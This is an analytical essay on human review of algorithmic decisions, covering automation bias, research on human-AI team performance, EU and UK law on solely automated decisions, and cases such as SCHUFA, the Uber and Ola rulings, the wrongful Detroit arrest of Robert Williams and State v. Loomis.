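Even a reviewer who finds an error and has formal discretion to override the system may let the error stand. EDPS points out that people hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. They may also feel unqualified to question it when it works with complex or highly specialized data.

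### Checking a system chosen because it outperforms people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in 1983, writing about industrial automation. Managers often automate a decision because the machine makes it better than the operator does. If they then ask the operator to check the machine, they are relying on the judgment they have just found inadequate. The operator also gets less practice, so her skills decline. Green and Chen make much the same point about risk scores. Governments use algorithms to improve on human decisions, then ask the same humans to oversee the algorithms. Green and Chen call this "an empty cycle of oversight".

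*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of this idea. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper expresses each difference in performance in standard deviations so that the experiments can be compared.

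On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. The combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better than the person, but it beat both, by 0.46, when the person was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

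| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

When people worked with the AI on hotel reviews, errors rose from the AI's 27 per 100 to 31. With birds, errors fell from 27 to 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors (63%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

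This supports Bainbridge where the algorithm is better than the reviewer, which is the usual reason to buy one. But review can still help in some of those cases. The rent official might sort 1,000 claims less accurately than the software and still do better on the dozen where the tax record is out of date, as long as she can tell which ones they are.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older predictive systems, but the same pattern appears with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

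The gap of 0.35 is larger than the 0.23 of 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and few of the newer experiments tested the AI alone, so only 171 of the 1,955 results are relevant to that comparison. The researchers checked just 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process, so mistakes may remain. Neither average measures how often reviewers catch errors, because in many of the experiments people used AI as an assistant instead of checking its decisions, and the better performer was sometimes the human. For premise 3, the most relevant figure is still the 0.54 loss from 2024, because it compares an algorithm that outperforms the person with the same algorithm and a person working together.

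### Explanations, training and judging first

Explanations of software outputs have little measured benefit for catching errors, though policymakers who want "meaningful" review often ask for them. They did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's 2019 study. Loan participants who got explanations did rely on the algorithm somewhat more when it performed well, the only success among the ten combinations, but the opposite happened in the pretrial setting. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explanations or from telling people how confident the AI was, a safeguard EDPS recommends.

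Explanations can also do harm. Green cites experiments in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more, including one in which the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see the model's inner workings became worse at detecting its mistakes. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, reports that participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and repeated experience with the algorithm.

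The newest evidence is slightly more favorable to explanations. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from generative AI when it provided explanations. But the gain is measured against people working alone, and someone can achieve it simply by following a good AI more often. It doesn't show whether that person would notice a bad output. The comparison is also exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

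Training has a poor record too. According to Green, automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Green and Chen's participants did worse when they learned the true outcome after every case, which should have been ideal training. This seems to be because outcomes are all or nothing. After seeing whether the first defendant violated the terms of release, many people switched to predictions of 0% or 100%. In the pretrial setting, the share of predictions that matched the algorithm's fell from 43% to an average of 26%. These results show that one kind of feedback backfires in one kind of task. They do not rule out teaching officials where their software tends to fail, for example when tax records are outdated.

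Judging first has the best support of the three remedies. It gave the highest accuracy in both of Green and Chen's settings and much smaller racial disparities. Compared with showing the prediction from the start, it reduced the racial gap in the algorithm's upward influence by 81.5%. But accuracy improved by only 1.0% for pretrial cases and 1.4% for loans, and people still did worse than the algorithm alone. They also remained unable to judge the algorithm's accuracy, and rated it lower when it had performed better. An agency could reasonably adopt the method to reduce bias, but should not expect it to make officials good at detecting errors. The method also takes time, because the official must work through the whole file before the software can help.

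Two other changes look promising. The first is social accountability, which means having to answer to others for a decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that it reduces automation bias, but it would need careful design because fear of blame also keeps some reviewers from overriding the algorithm. The second is to divide the work, so that the person and the AI handle different parts of the task and nobody has to review a complete decision. In the 2026 analysis, divided work was associated with better results, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned parts of the task in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. Under this arrangement, the official would check facts that the software cannot, such as whether the man still has his job. Most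 review requirements do not assign her this role.

### When people do catch errors

Reviewers who catch errors can usually tell the right answer without the algorithm. People who classify bird images, for example, can see the bird. The Parliament Magazine article mentions drivers who took over from an autonomous car in danger and the millions of users who have spotted false statements by chatbots. The chatbot example is weaker than it sounds, because nobody counts the false statements that users believed. The best-known example from government is the Allegheny County screening staff.

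Laboratory studies often remove this advantage, so reviewers may perform worse in them than they would at work. Green and Chen note that most of their participants had no experience of bail or lending decisions, and say that such experiments cannot replace evaluations in real settings. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. But the radiologists and the bankers were professionals, and they did not reliably resist bad advice either.

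Laboratory experiments can also overstate how well reviewers perform. Green and Chen's participants judged 40 cases, earned a bonus for accuracy and had no manager telling them to hurry. An official who handles thousands of claims a year, nearly all of them scored correctly, has much less reason to stay alert. Experiments with officials doing their normal work would show which distortion is larger, but few exist. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that even in US criminal justice, where researchers have studied risk scores most, almost all the evidence comes from laboratory and observational studies.

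## Token review and the legal test of a solely automated decision

The reviewers in those experiments were at least trying to judge the cases. An organization that adds a reviewer only to keep a law from applying doesn't need that effort. If an official at the rent agency clicks "confirm" on each refusal, the agency can say that its decisions are not solely automated and that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, even though it sends the same refusals it would have sent without the official.

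Green points out that laws on solely automated decisions, read literally, do not apply if a human is even nominally involved. They may therefore encourage token review, in which a person formally reviews the decision but has no real influence on it. A claimant can then end up with less protection than under full automation, because the safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply and nobody has really looked at the case.

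### The regulators' test

The European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in their 2018 guidelines. Under their test, human intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as summarized in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber and Ola cases.

The rent official would lack authority if only her manager could reverse a refusal. She would lack competence if she did not know the benefit rules or what the score measures. An inspector could check both using job descriptions and training records. Checking whether she has any real influence is much harder, because an official who studies a file and agrees with the software leaves the same signature as one who never opened it.

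The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published more detailed guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. By that standard, an official who sees only the score and the data behind it cannot review the decision meaningfully, however carefully she reads them. Such guidance does not bind courts, which have developed their own answers.

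### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the credit scores that SCHUFA, a German company, sells to banks and other firms. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong.

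SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

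The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score, and no one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the third condition, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is low. They concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score is itself the decision.

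The judges worried that OQ would otherwise have nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. SCHUFA could avoid giving one by saying that it decided nothing, and the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

As a result, EU law prohibits this kind of scoring unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts that it did, because the German statute regulates how firms use scores but not how agencies produce them.

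SCHUFA is an important ruling for token review because the CJEU located the decision at the point when the software produced the score, so it did not have to ask whether a banker's later review was genuine. Having a banker review the score before refusing a loan therefore does not take the score outside Article 22 if the score still largely determines the answer. The CJEU never examined how bank employees handled loan applications. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores.

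How this applies to an agency that runs its own software is less clear. The judges were worried about a gap that arose because one company produced the score and another acted on it. The rent agency does both, but the judges' broad reading of "decision" could still cover its fraud score. The Dutch authority seems to take a similar possibility seriously. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter to the minister responsible for taxation, it urged the tax administration to plan how to test its automated selection tools against Article 22.

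### The Uber and Ola cases

The Amsterdam courts examined the reviewers in the case of four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decision. Uber answered that its software only raised a signal, that a specialized team then investigated under internal protocols, and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account.

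In 2021 the district court relied on Uber's explanation in finding "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. On paper, requiring two trained employees to agree looks like a stronger safeguard than most human review requirements demand.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those three drivers or let them give their side (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*). The judges found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to a passage quoted by Fountain Court (2023), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the drivers' counsel. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted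 a blocked driver and based its decision on the conversation (WageIndicator, *April 2023*).

The remaining driver lost. Uber said, without dispute, that its staff had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found this enough to make actual human intervention plausible. The inference is reasonable, but an interview is a weak test of influence because staff can hold one after making up their minds. A company that wants to stay outside Article 22 could conclude that it should hold a short interview and keep a record of it.

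Ola, another ride-hailing company, lost both in the district court and on appeal. In 2021 the district court ordered it to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first time a Dutch court had recognized such a right. WageIndicator reports that on appeal the drivers sought information about Ola's fraud probability score, its "earning profile" of each driver and its allocation of rides. The appeal court largely granted their requests. According to Metikoš, the companies had to disclose which factors their systems considered and how much weight each factor had in aggregate. The court also rejected their argument that trade secrecy justified withholding everything.

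These rulings close part of the loophole but give companies more reason to use the rest of it. The court held that the right to this information covers only solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed did not get the explanation that the other three did. Metikoš thinks this reading is too narrow, since an algorithm can be crucial to a decision even when a person makes it. He prefers the approach of the Austrian authority, which in 2020 granted such a request even though the decision was not fully automated. Under that approach, an organization could not avoid explaining its software by adding a human reviewer.

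The drivers won in court but did not immediately get their information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that in October 2023 a court penalized Uber €584,000 for failing to comply.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The Dutch authority went much further on 17 August 2026, when it fined Uber almost €825 million. The case began in 2020 with a complaint to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the fine concerns temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

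The authority found that Uber had no human reviewer at all, so the fine shows that regulators will punish unlawful automation heavily, but not how they would treat a token reviewer. Uber says it will appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If Uber makes that argument on appeal, the case could test what counts as a review. In a separate Dutch class action, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber also breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically.

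Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in 2020 guidance that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put that idea into statute with its test of "meaningful human involvement". The Act's question about reliance on profiling resembles the one in SCHUFA. British courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it does not bind them because the CJEU decided it after the UK left the EU.

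The British reform also weakens the incentive for token review. A lender that lets software refuse ordinary loan applications no longer faces a general prohibition, so a nominal reviewer would spare it only the duties that Parliament attached to automated decisions. The incentive remains strong for decisions that use specially protected data, because the old prohibition still largely applies to them.

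### Two agencies with the same override rate

Regulators and courts can't reliably identify token review just by counting how often reviewers disagree with the software, convenient as that would be. Suppose two rent agencies each override 20 of the 1,000 refusals their software recommends. Officials at Agency A read every file and call former employers, while those at Agency B sign everything unless a claimant's lawyer has written to them.

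| | Agency A | Agency B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended refusals that are wrong | 22 | 200 |
| Wrong refusals that officials correct | 18 | 20 |
| Correct refusals that officials overturn | 2 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 82% | 10% |
| Valid claims that the agency still refuses | 4 | 180 |

Two agencies could each override 2% of their software's recommendations, Agency A because its software is good and its officials are careful, and Agency B because its officials are not checking. A regulator that knows only the override rate would have to treat them alike, and if it regards 98% agreement as proof of token review, it will wrongly accuse Agency A.

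A high override rate is just as ambiguous. If officials override 30% of the software's refusals and are usually right, they are clearly independent, but the software is poor. If they are usually wrong, the software may be fine and the officials are making the decisions worse.

Making the override rate a legal target would be worse. If a regulator told Agency A to reach 10%, its officials would have to make 80 more overrides. Only four wrong refusals are left to correct, so at least 76 of those overrides would be mistakes. The agency would look more independent while making worse decisions.

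Override records can still be useful in extreme cases. If officials have signed thousands of refusals without changing any, and many later proved wrong, they are probably not reviewing them. The Amsterdam appeal court looked for cases in which a conversation with the driver had affected the outcome. Such cases are more informative than an override rate, but they would show only that reviewers sometimes affect decisions. To tell Agency A from Agency B, a regulator has to find out which refusals were wrong, for instance by having other officials decide a sample of claims without seeing the score.

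The same difficulty affects the SCHUFA test. A lender's decisions can almost always match the score because the lender follows it, or because the lender's own investigation usually reaches the same result. The lender "draws strongly" on the score only in the first case. The CJEU did not have to distinguish between the two cases, because the Wiesbaden court had already found that low scores lead to refusals.

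### The "humanwashing" charge

Some critics think that terms like "human in the loop" make token review easier to promote. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the use of this phrase to greenwashing, in which companies make products sound better for the environment than they are. They define humanwashing as language that puts a system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks.

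They argue that the phrase "in the loop" confuses information with control. In early work on remotely operated machines, a human was part of a control loop because sensors sent information to the operator and her instructions went back to the machine. But when a colleague promises to keep someone "in the loop", he usually means that she will be informed and probably won't have to do anything. A rent official who sees each score on her screen is in the loop in this second sense, but the agency's press office can use the same phrase to suggest that she controls the result.

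Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has studied it. If the human has no evident effect, they consider the claim of human involvement likely to be humanwashing. The advice is sensible, but their paper is an argument about language and does not measure how often organizations mislead people this way. They propose surveys and observation to find out what reviewers actually do. They go too far in suggesting that people lose all GDPR protection once a human is involved, because the CJEU confirmed in SCHUFA that any processing of personal data must follow the regulation's general principles, including fairness and accuracy.

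Defenders of the current rules can reply that courts disregard nominal review. The Amsterdam appeal court did so even though Uber described a team, written protocols and a rule that two people must agree. It also held Uber's failure to show what the team contributed against the company, which matters because drivers cannot observe Uber's internal process. Under SCHUFA, an organization may be making an automated decision even if someone else formally takes the final step.

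The loophole is therefore narrower than the wording of Article 22 suggests, at least for people who reach a court. That can take years, as it did for OQ, who complained in October 2018 and got the CJEU's ruling more than five years later. The drivers in Amsterdam had a union's support. A tenant who does not know that software was involved has no reason to sue.

The courts also ask whether a person took a real part in the decision, not how well that person finds errors. An official could have full authority, know the benefit rules, read the whole file and still follow a wrong score, as radiologists did with wrong AI suggestions on mammograms. Her refusal of a claim would probably not count as solely automated, so the claimant would have no right under Article 22 to contest it.

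## How responsibility shifts from designers to reviewers

If an official signs a wrongful refusal and the mistake becomes public, the agency can point to her signature, although she did not choose the software, supply last year's tax record or decide how many files she must clear in a day. Green argues that review requirements do a separate harm by moving accountability from agency leaders and software vendors to front-line staff, who have little power over the system.

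He thinks this would happen even if reviewers were good at catching errors. That is plausible, though the harm would be smaller. If the rent official caught 45 of the software's 50 errors, five tenants would still receive refusals she had approved, and her good record would make those five look like her own mistakes.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had only limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator. Blame can shift this way by accident, so critics do not have to show that anyone planned it.

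One of Elish's cases is the March 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers fixing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. The pipes that should have replaced this water couldn't, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and switched them off.

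In the terms of human review, the operators made a wrongful override, because they stopped an automatic system that was right. But many other people had shaped their situation.

| Who | What they controlled |
| --- | --- |
| Designers | A control room with no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators relied on a different tank that stayed full |
| Managers | The decision to keep running the reactor although the pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and valve tests that cut corners |
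| Regulators | Rules on valve maintenance, which one of their own officials considered too weak |
| Maintenance workers | The closed valve and the interrupted flow |
| Operators | The backup pumps |

Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended better control room design, but also wrote that it would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish says that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that "human error" usually means an operator's error and leaves out the humans who designed the control room.

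The law can assign blame in advance. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, even if the autopilot does most of the flying. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. According to Elish, if the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. A rent agency's rules could have the same effect if they describe the score as advice. A bad score would then not count as a malfunction, and the official who followed it would have made the mistake.

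Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. Patients' lawyers sued the manufacturer, and a New York Times headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". The technician could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had studied them for months and found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has studied the causes.

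Her evidence is a handful of accidents and the news coverage of them, so it can't show how often operators take the blame or how much of it shifts to them from others. Researchers could measure that shift by describing the same wrongful refusal to two groups, mentioning a reviewer to only one of them, and asking both how much they blame the agency and the software's maker. If people blamed the reviewer but blamed the agency and the maker no less, the shift that Green describes would not have occurred.

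### The argument in steps

Applied to review requirements, the argument runs as follows:

1. When a decision does harm, people tend to blame the last person who acted.
2. A review requirement guarantees that there is such a person.
3. The causes often lie in the algorithm's design, its data, the agency's staffing or the decision to use the algorithm at all, and the reviewer controls none of these.
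4. Therefore the blame falls on someone who cannot remove the causes, while the people who can remove them come under less pressure to do so.

Step 2 holds wherever the law requires a reviewer to approve every decision. Where the law requires only reconsideration on request, no reviewer sees the claims of tenants who never ask. Step 3 needs checking in each case, because some mistakes are entirely the reviewer's own. The weakest part is the last clause of step 4, which assumes that blaming one person relieves another of blame. An agency could both discipline the official and repair the software. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit is a good test of both steps, because his lawsuit revealed a lot about who did what.

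### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The security cameras didn't get a clear picture of him because the light was poor and a baseball cap hid much of his face. The fullest account of what the police did next is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and a University of Michigan law clinic filed for Williams. The complaint gives his side, but it quotes several police officials who agreed with much of it.

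The police did nothing for five months. In March 2019, Detective Levan Adams had the Michigan State Police run a facial recognition search on a blurry still from the footage. The software matched the still to an expired driver's license photo of Williams, but not to his current one, which was also on file. The report stated in capital letters that it was an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest. It left out the software's confidence score and the other possible matches.

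Another detective, Donald Bussa, took over in May. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Bussa failed to get any of the store's employees to view a photo lineup. He turned instead to a security consultant who had watched the same footage but had not been in the store. A colleague told her that facial recognition had already produced a match. She compared six photos with a still from the video and picked Williams.

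This mostly repeated the first piece of evidence, though it looked like a second. The software had searched a database for someone who resembled the man in the still, and the consultant then looked for the photo that most resembled him. ACLU (2024) calls this a rigged lineup, because a computer has chosen one of the photos for its likeness to the thief and nobody has checked whether that person could have committed the crime.

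Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. He described the match as a "hit" and did not mention that the consultant was not an eyewitness. His supervisors were out, so a sergeant from the timekeeping office, who had no investigative experience, approved the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved it without having seen the video. None of the three detectives who handled the case stopped it either.

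On 9 January 2020, officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still, he held it up to his face and asked whether they could tell it was not him. One detective said that "the computer must have gotten it wrong", according to the complaint quoted in PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, but nobody had asked him where he was. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks later.

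### Who took the blame in Detroit

Green reports that all three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the people who had used it. James Craig, the police chief at the time, did the same. In 2021 he told the television program *60 Minutes* that facial recognition had not failed, and that "what failed was a horrible investigation". He said the department had by then disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

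The exhibits listed in the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of James Craig* (2023) include a reprimand of Adams, disciplinary notices for two other officers, and a letter removing one of those two from an appointed post. Craig testified that the chief appoints officers at the rank of captain and above, so the discipline seems to have reached a senior officer. That is higher up than the idea of a moral crumple zone would suggest, but still well below the people who brought in the technology.

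Craig had also made statements suggesting that responsibility lay higher in the department. At a public meeting in July 2020 he called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", but said it would not have happened under a policy the department adopted in September 2019. That policy limited facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions and required colleagues to review each match. If Craig was right, the lack of such a policy was one of the causes, and policy was partly his responsibility. He testified that he reviewed new policies before sending them to the civilian board that approves them. The September 2019 policy took effect more than three months before the arrest, but it did not require anyone to review older warrants that relied on the technology.

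He also estimated that facial recognition used alone would misidentify people 96% of the time. Green takes this as an admission that the system is nearly always wrong, while Craig apparently meant that a lead needs investigation. Either way, detectives would have to rule out 96 of every 100 leads. If they discarded 90% of those and kept all four correct ones, they would still pursue about ten innocent people for every four guilty ones.

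Green concludes that the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility than the officers, because they adopted a system with low accuracy on Black faces in a city where most residents are Black. Other cases partly support him. In July 2019 Detroit police had arrested another man, Michael Oliver, after a false match. In August 2023 the ACLU of Michigan learned of a third false arrest that followed a nearly identical pattern, this time of a woman who was eight months pregnant. James White, who succeeded Craig, also blamed bad police work for that arrest, BridgeDetroit reports. One sloppy investigation is a less convincing explanation when the same mistake keeps happening. However, Bussa was also the detective in the Oliver case, so either his carelessness or the department's failure to train him could explain two of the three arrests.

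### The settlement

Public blame and legal liability fell on different parties. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the defendants were the detective, the city and its police chief, not the software companies. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000. The moral crumple zone therefore did not protect the city from paying, though it may have protected the companies and the technology's reputation.

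The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, contains the terms. The city admitted no liability, but it accepted new rules that it may not weaken, and that the court can enforce, for four years. Officers can no longer make an arrest based on a match and a lineup alone, and need other reliable evidence. They must attach the search report to any warrant request that names the person it identified, and the report must disclose the image they used, anything that makes it unreliable, and the age of the matching photo. The department also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between 2017 and August 2023.

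These terms correct several of the institutional causes. A magistrate who sees a blurry still and an old license photo has a much better chance of noticing a weak case. But the rules still rely on reviewers. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each lead, and the 2019 policy had already required two levels of review. The rules also treat any violation as major misconduct, punishable by dismissal. An officer can lose his job for misusing the system, but a police chief can keep using an inaccurate system without breaking any of the rules.

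Williams at first wanted only an apology and a policy change, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). He got the policy change more than four years after his arrest. That is some evidence for step 4, because Craig had called the case indefensible by July 2020, but disciplining officers did not lead the department to ban arrests based on a match and a lineup. The lawsuit and the publicity over the third arrest did more to bring about the ban.

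### Objective tool or second opinion

Institutions can prepare this defense before anything goes wrong. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as precise and objective while calling it a mere "second opinion". Green argues that such rhetoric lets an agency take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame the operator for its failures.

Calling the tool objective and precise does not strictly contradict calling it a second opinion, since a precise tool can still deserve a check. But together the two claims expose the caseworker to blame for either kind of mistake. If she follows a wrong score, she has failed to treat it as a second opinion. If she overrides a correct one, she has ignored an objective and precise tool. If she overrides a wrong one, the job seeker gets the right help, but probably nobody notices. She therefore has little to gain from catching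 an error, and following the score is often safer because she can at least say that her decision matched it.

If an agency takes credit for the algorithm's correct scores, it should also take responsibility for the wrong ones, including those that a caseworker missed.

### When the reviewer deserves blame

Some reviewers are negligent, and Bussa is a strong example if the complaint is accurate. The report he received stated that the match was not enough for an arrest. The software did not make him omit that his witness had not seen the thief, and a magistrate who knew this might have refused the warrant. His lack of training excuses some of his mistakes, but it hardly excuses that omission.

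Another defense of naming a reviewer is that otherwise nobody may be accountable. Elish herself thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. She cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that no one seems responsible for its failure. Removing the reviewer would not solve this problem. In Australia's largely automated Robodebt scheme, investigators had to trace responsibility through ministers and senior officials. But this defense is only a reason for the law to name somebody. The law could name the senior official who decided to use the algorithm, either alongside or instead of the person who signed the refusal.

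### Dividing responsibility by control

A fairer rule would hold people responsible for what they could have known and changed. On the facts alleged in the complaint, responsibility for Williams's arrest would be spread widely:

| What went wrong | Who could have changed it |
| --- | --- |
| The department had no facial recognition policy until April 2019 | Police leaders and the civilian board |
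| The search used a dark, blurry image | Adams and the staff who handled the search |
| The report omitted the confidence score and other matches | Michigan State Police, although Detroit could have asked for them |
| The lineup witness had not seen the thief | Bussa |
| The warrant request did not say so | Bussa |
| A sergeant with no investigative experience approved the request | The sergeant and the precinct's supervisors |
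| Nobody reviewed old warrants after the policy changed | Police leaders |

Green understates Bussa's share of the responsibility, since Bussa could have prevented the arrest by telling the magistrate the truth. But firing him would have fixed only two of the seven problems.

A useful test is whether a careful person in the same position would have made the same mistake. A careful detective would probably have looked for better evidence against Williams. A careful rent official with eight minutes per file and an outdated tax record would often have approved the same wrongful refusal, so whoever set the official's workload and supplied the data is mainly responsible. If the employer's letter was in the file and the official had time to read it, the official is responsible. If the vendor knew that the software misjudges people who have just lost their jobs and did not tell the agency, the vendor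 should answer for that.

To apply this test, investigators need to know what the official could see on her screen, how long she had, whether she could have refused to sign, and who had warned management about the software. Many agencies have no reason to keep records of this. Someone senior would also have to sign for the decision to use the algorithm and for the staffing of the review. Elish suggests that regulators also consider how people and machines interact when they certify automated systems. If an agency had to show that officials can catch the software's errors in eight minutes, it could not easily blame an official later for needing more time.

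## Judges and risk scores

A judge can question an algorithm much more easily than a rent official can. She has clear authority to reject its advice, she usually has to give reasons, and no manager sets a quota for how often she may disagree. Courts have also used risk scores long enough for researchers to check how judges' decisions turned out.

A risk score estimates a defendant's future behavior from what earlier defendants with similar records did. A pretrial score estimates how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested again before his case ends, and a sentencing score estimates how likely he is to reoffend after release. Both usually use new arrests to measure reoffending, although police never learn of many crimes and some of the people they arrest are innocent.

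*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where a bail judge gets a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report lists the facts behind the scores, such as prior arrests, and some that the algorithm ignores, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. At sentencing, the score is usually attached to a probation officer's report on the defendant's background. A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), presents such scores as a potential solution to judges' anxiety about predicting who will reoffend.

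### What the Wisconsin court decided

The leading case on sentencing scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His background report included three COMPAS scores on a scale from one to ten, and all three put him at high risk.

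The report warned that nobody should use the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

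Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, claiming that the score had violated his right to due process in three ways.

| Loomis's claim | The court's answer |
| --- | --- |
| He could not check the score's accuracy, because the developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret | He could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report, and argue that the score was wrong |
| The score described a group of people and not him | A judge may weigh it with other factors, but a sentence that it determined would raise due process problems |
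| The score took gender into account | This made predictions more accurate, and Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender |

The first answer is the weakest because Loomis could correct the number of arrests on the form but could not find out how much each arrest added to his score, or whether it added too much.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether he can safely stay in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score must state these limits and warn the judge that:

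- Northpointe has kept secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
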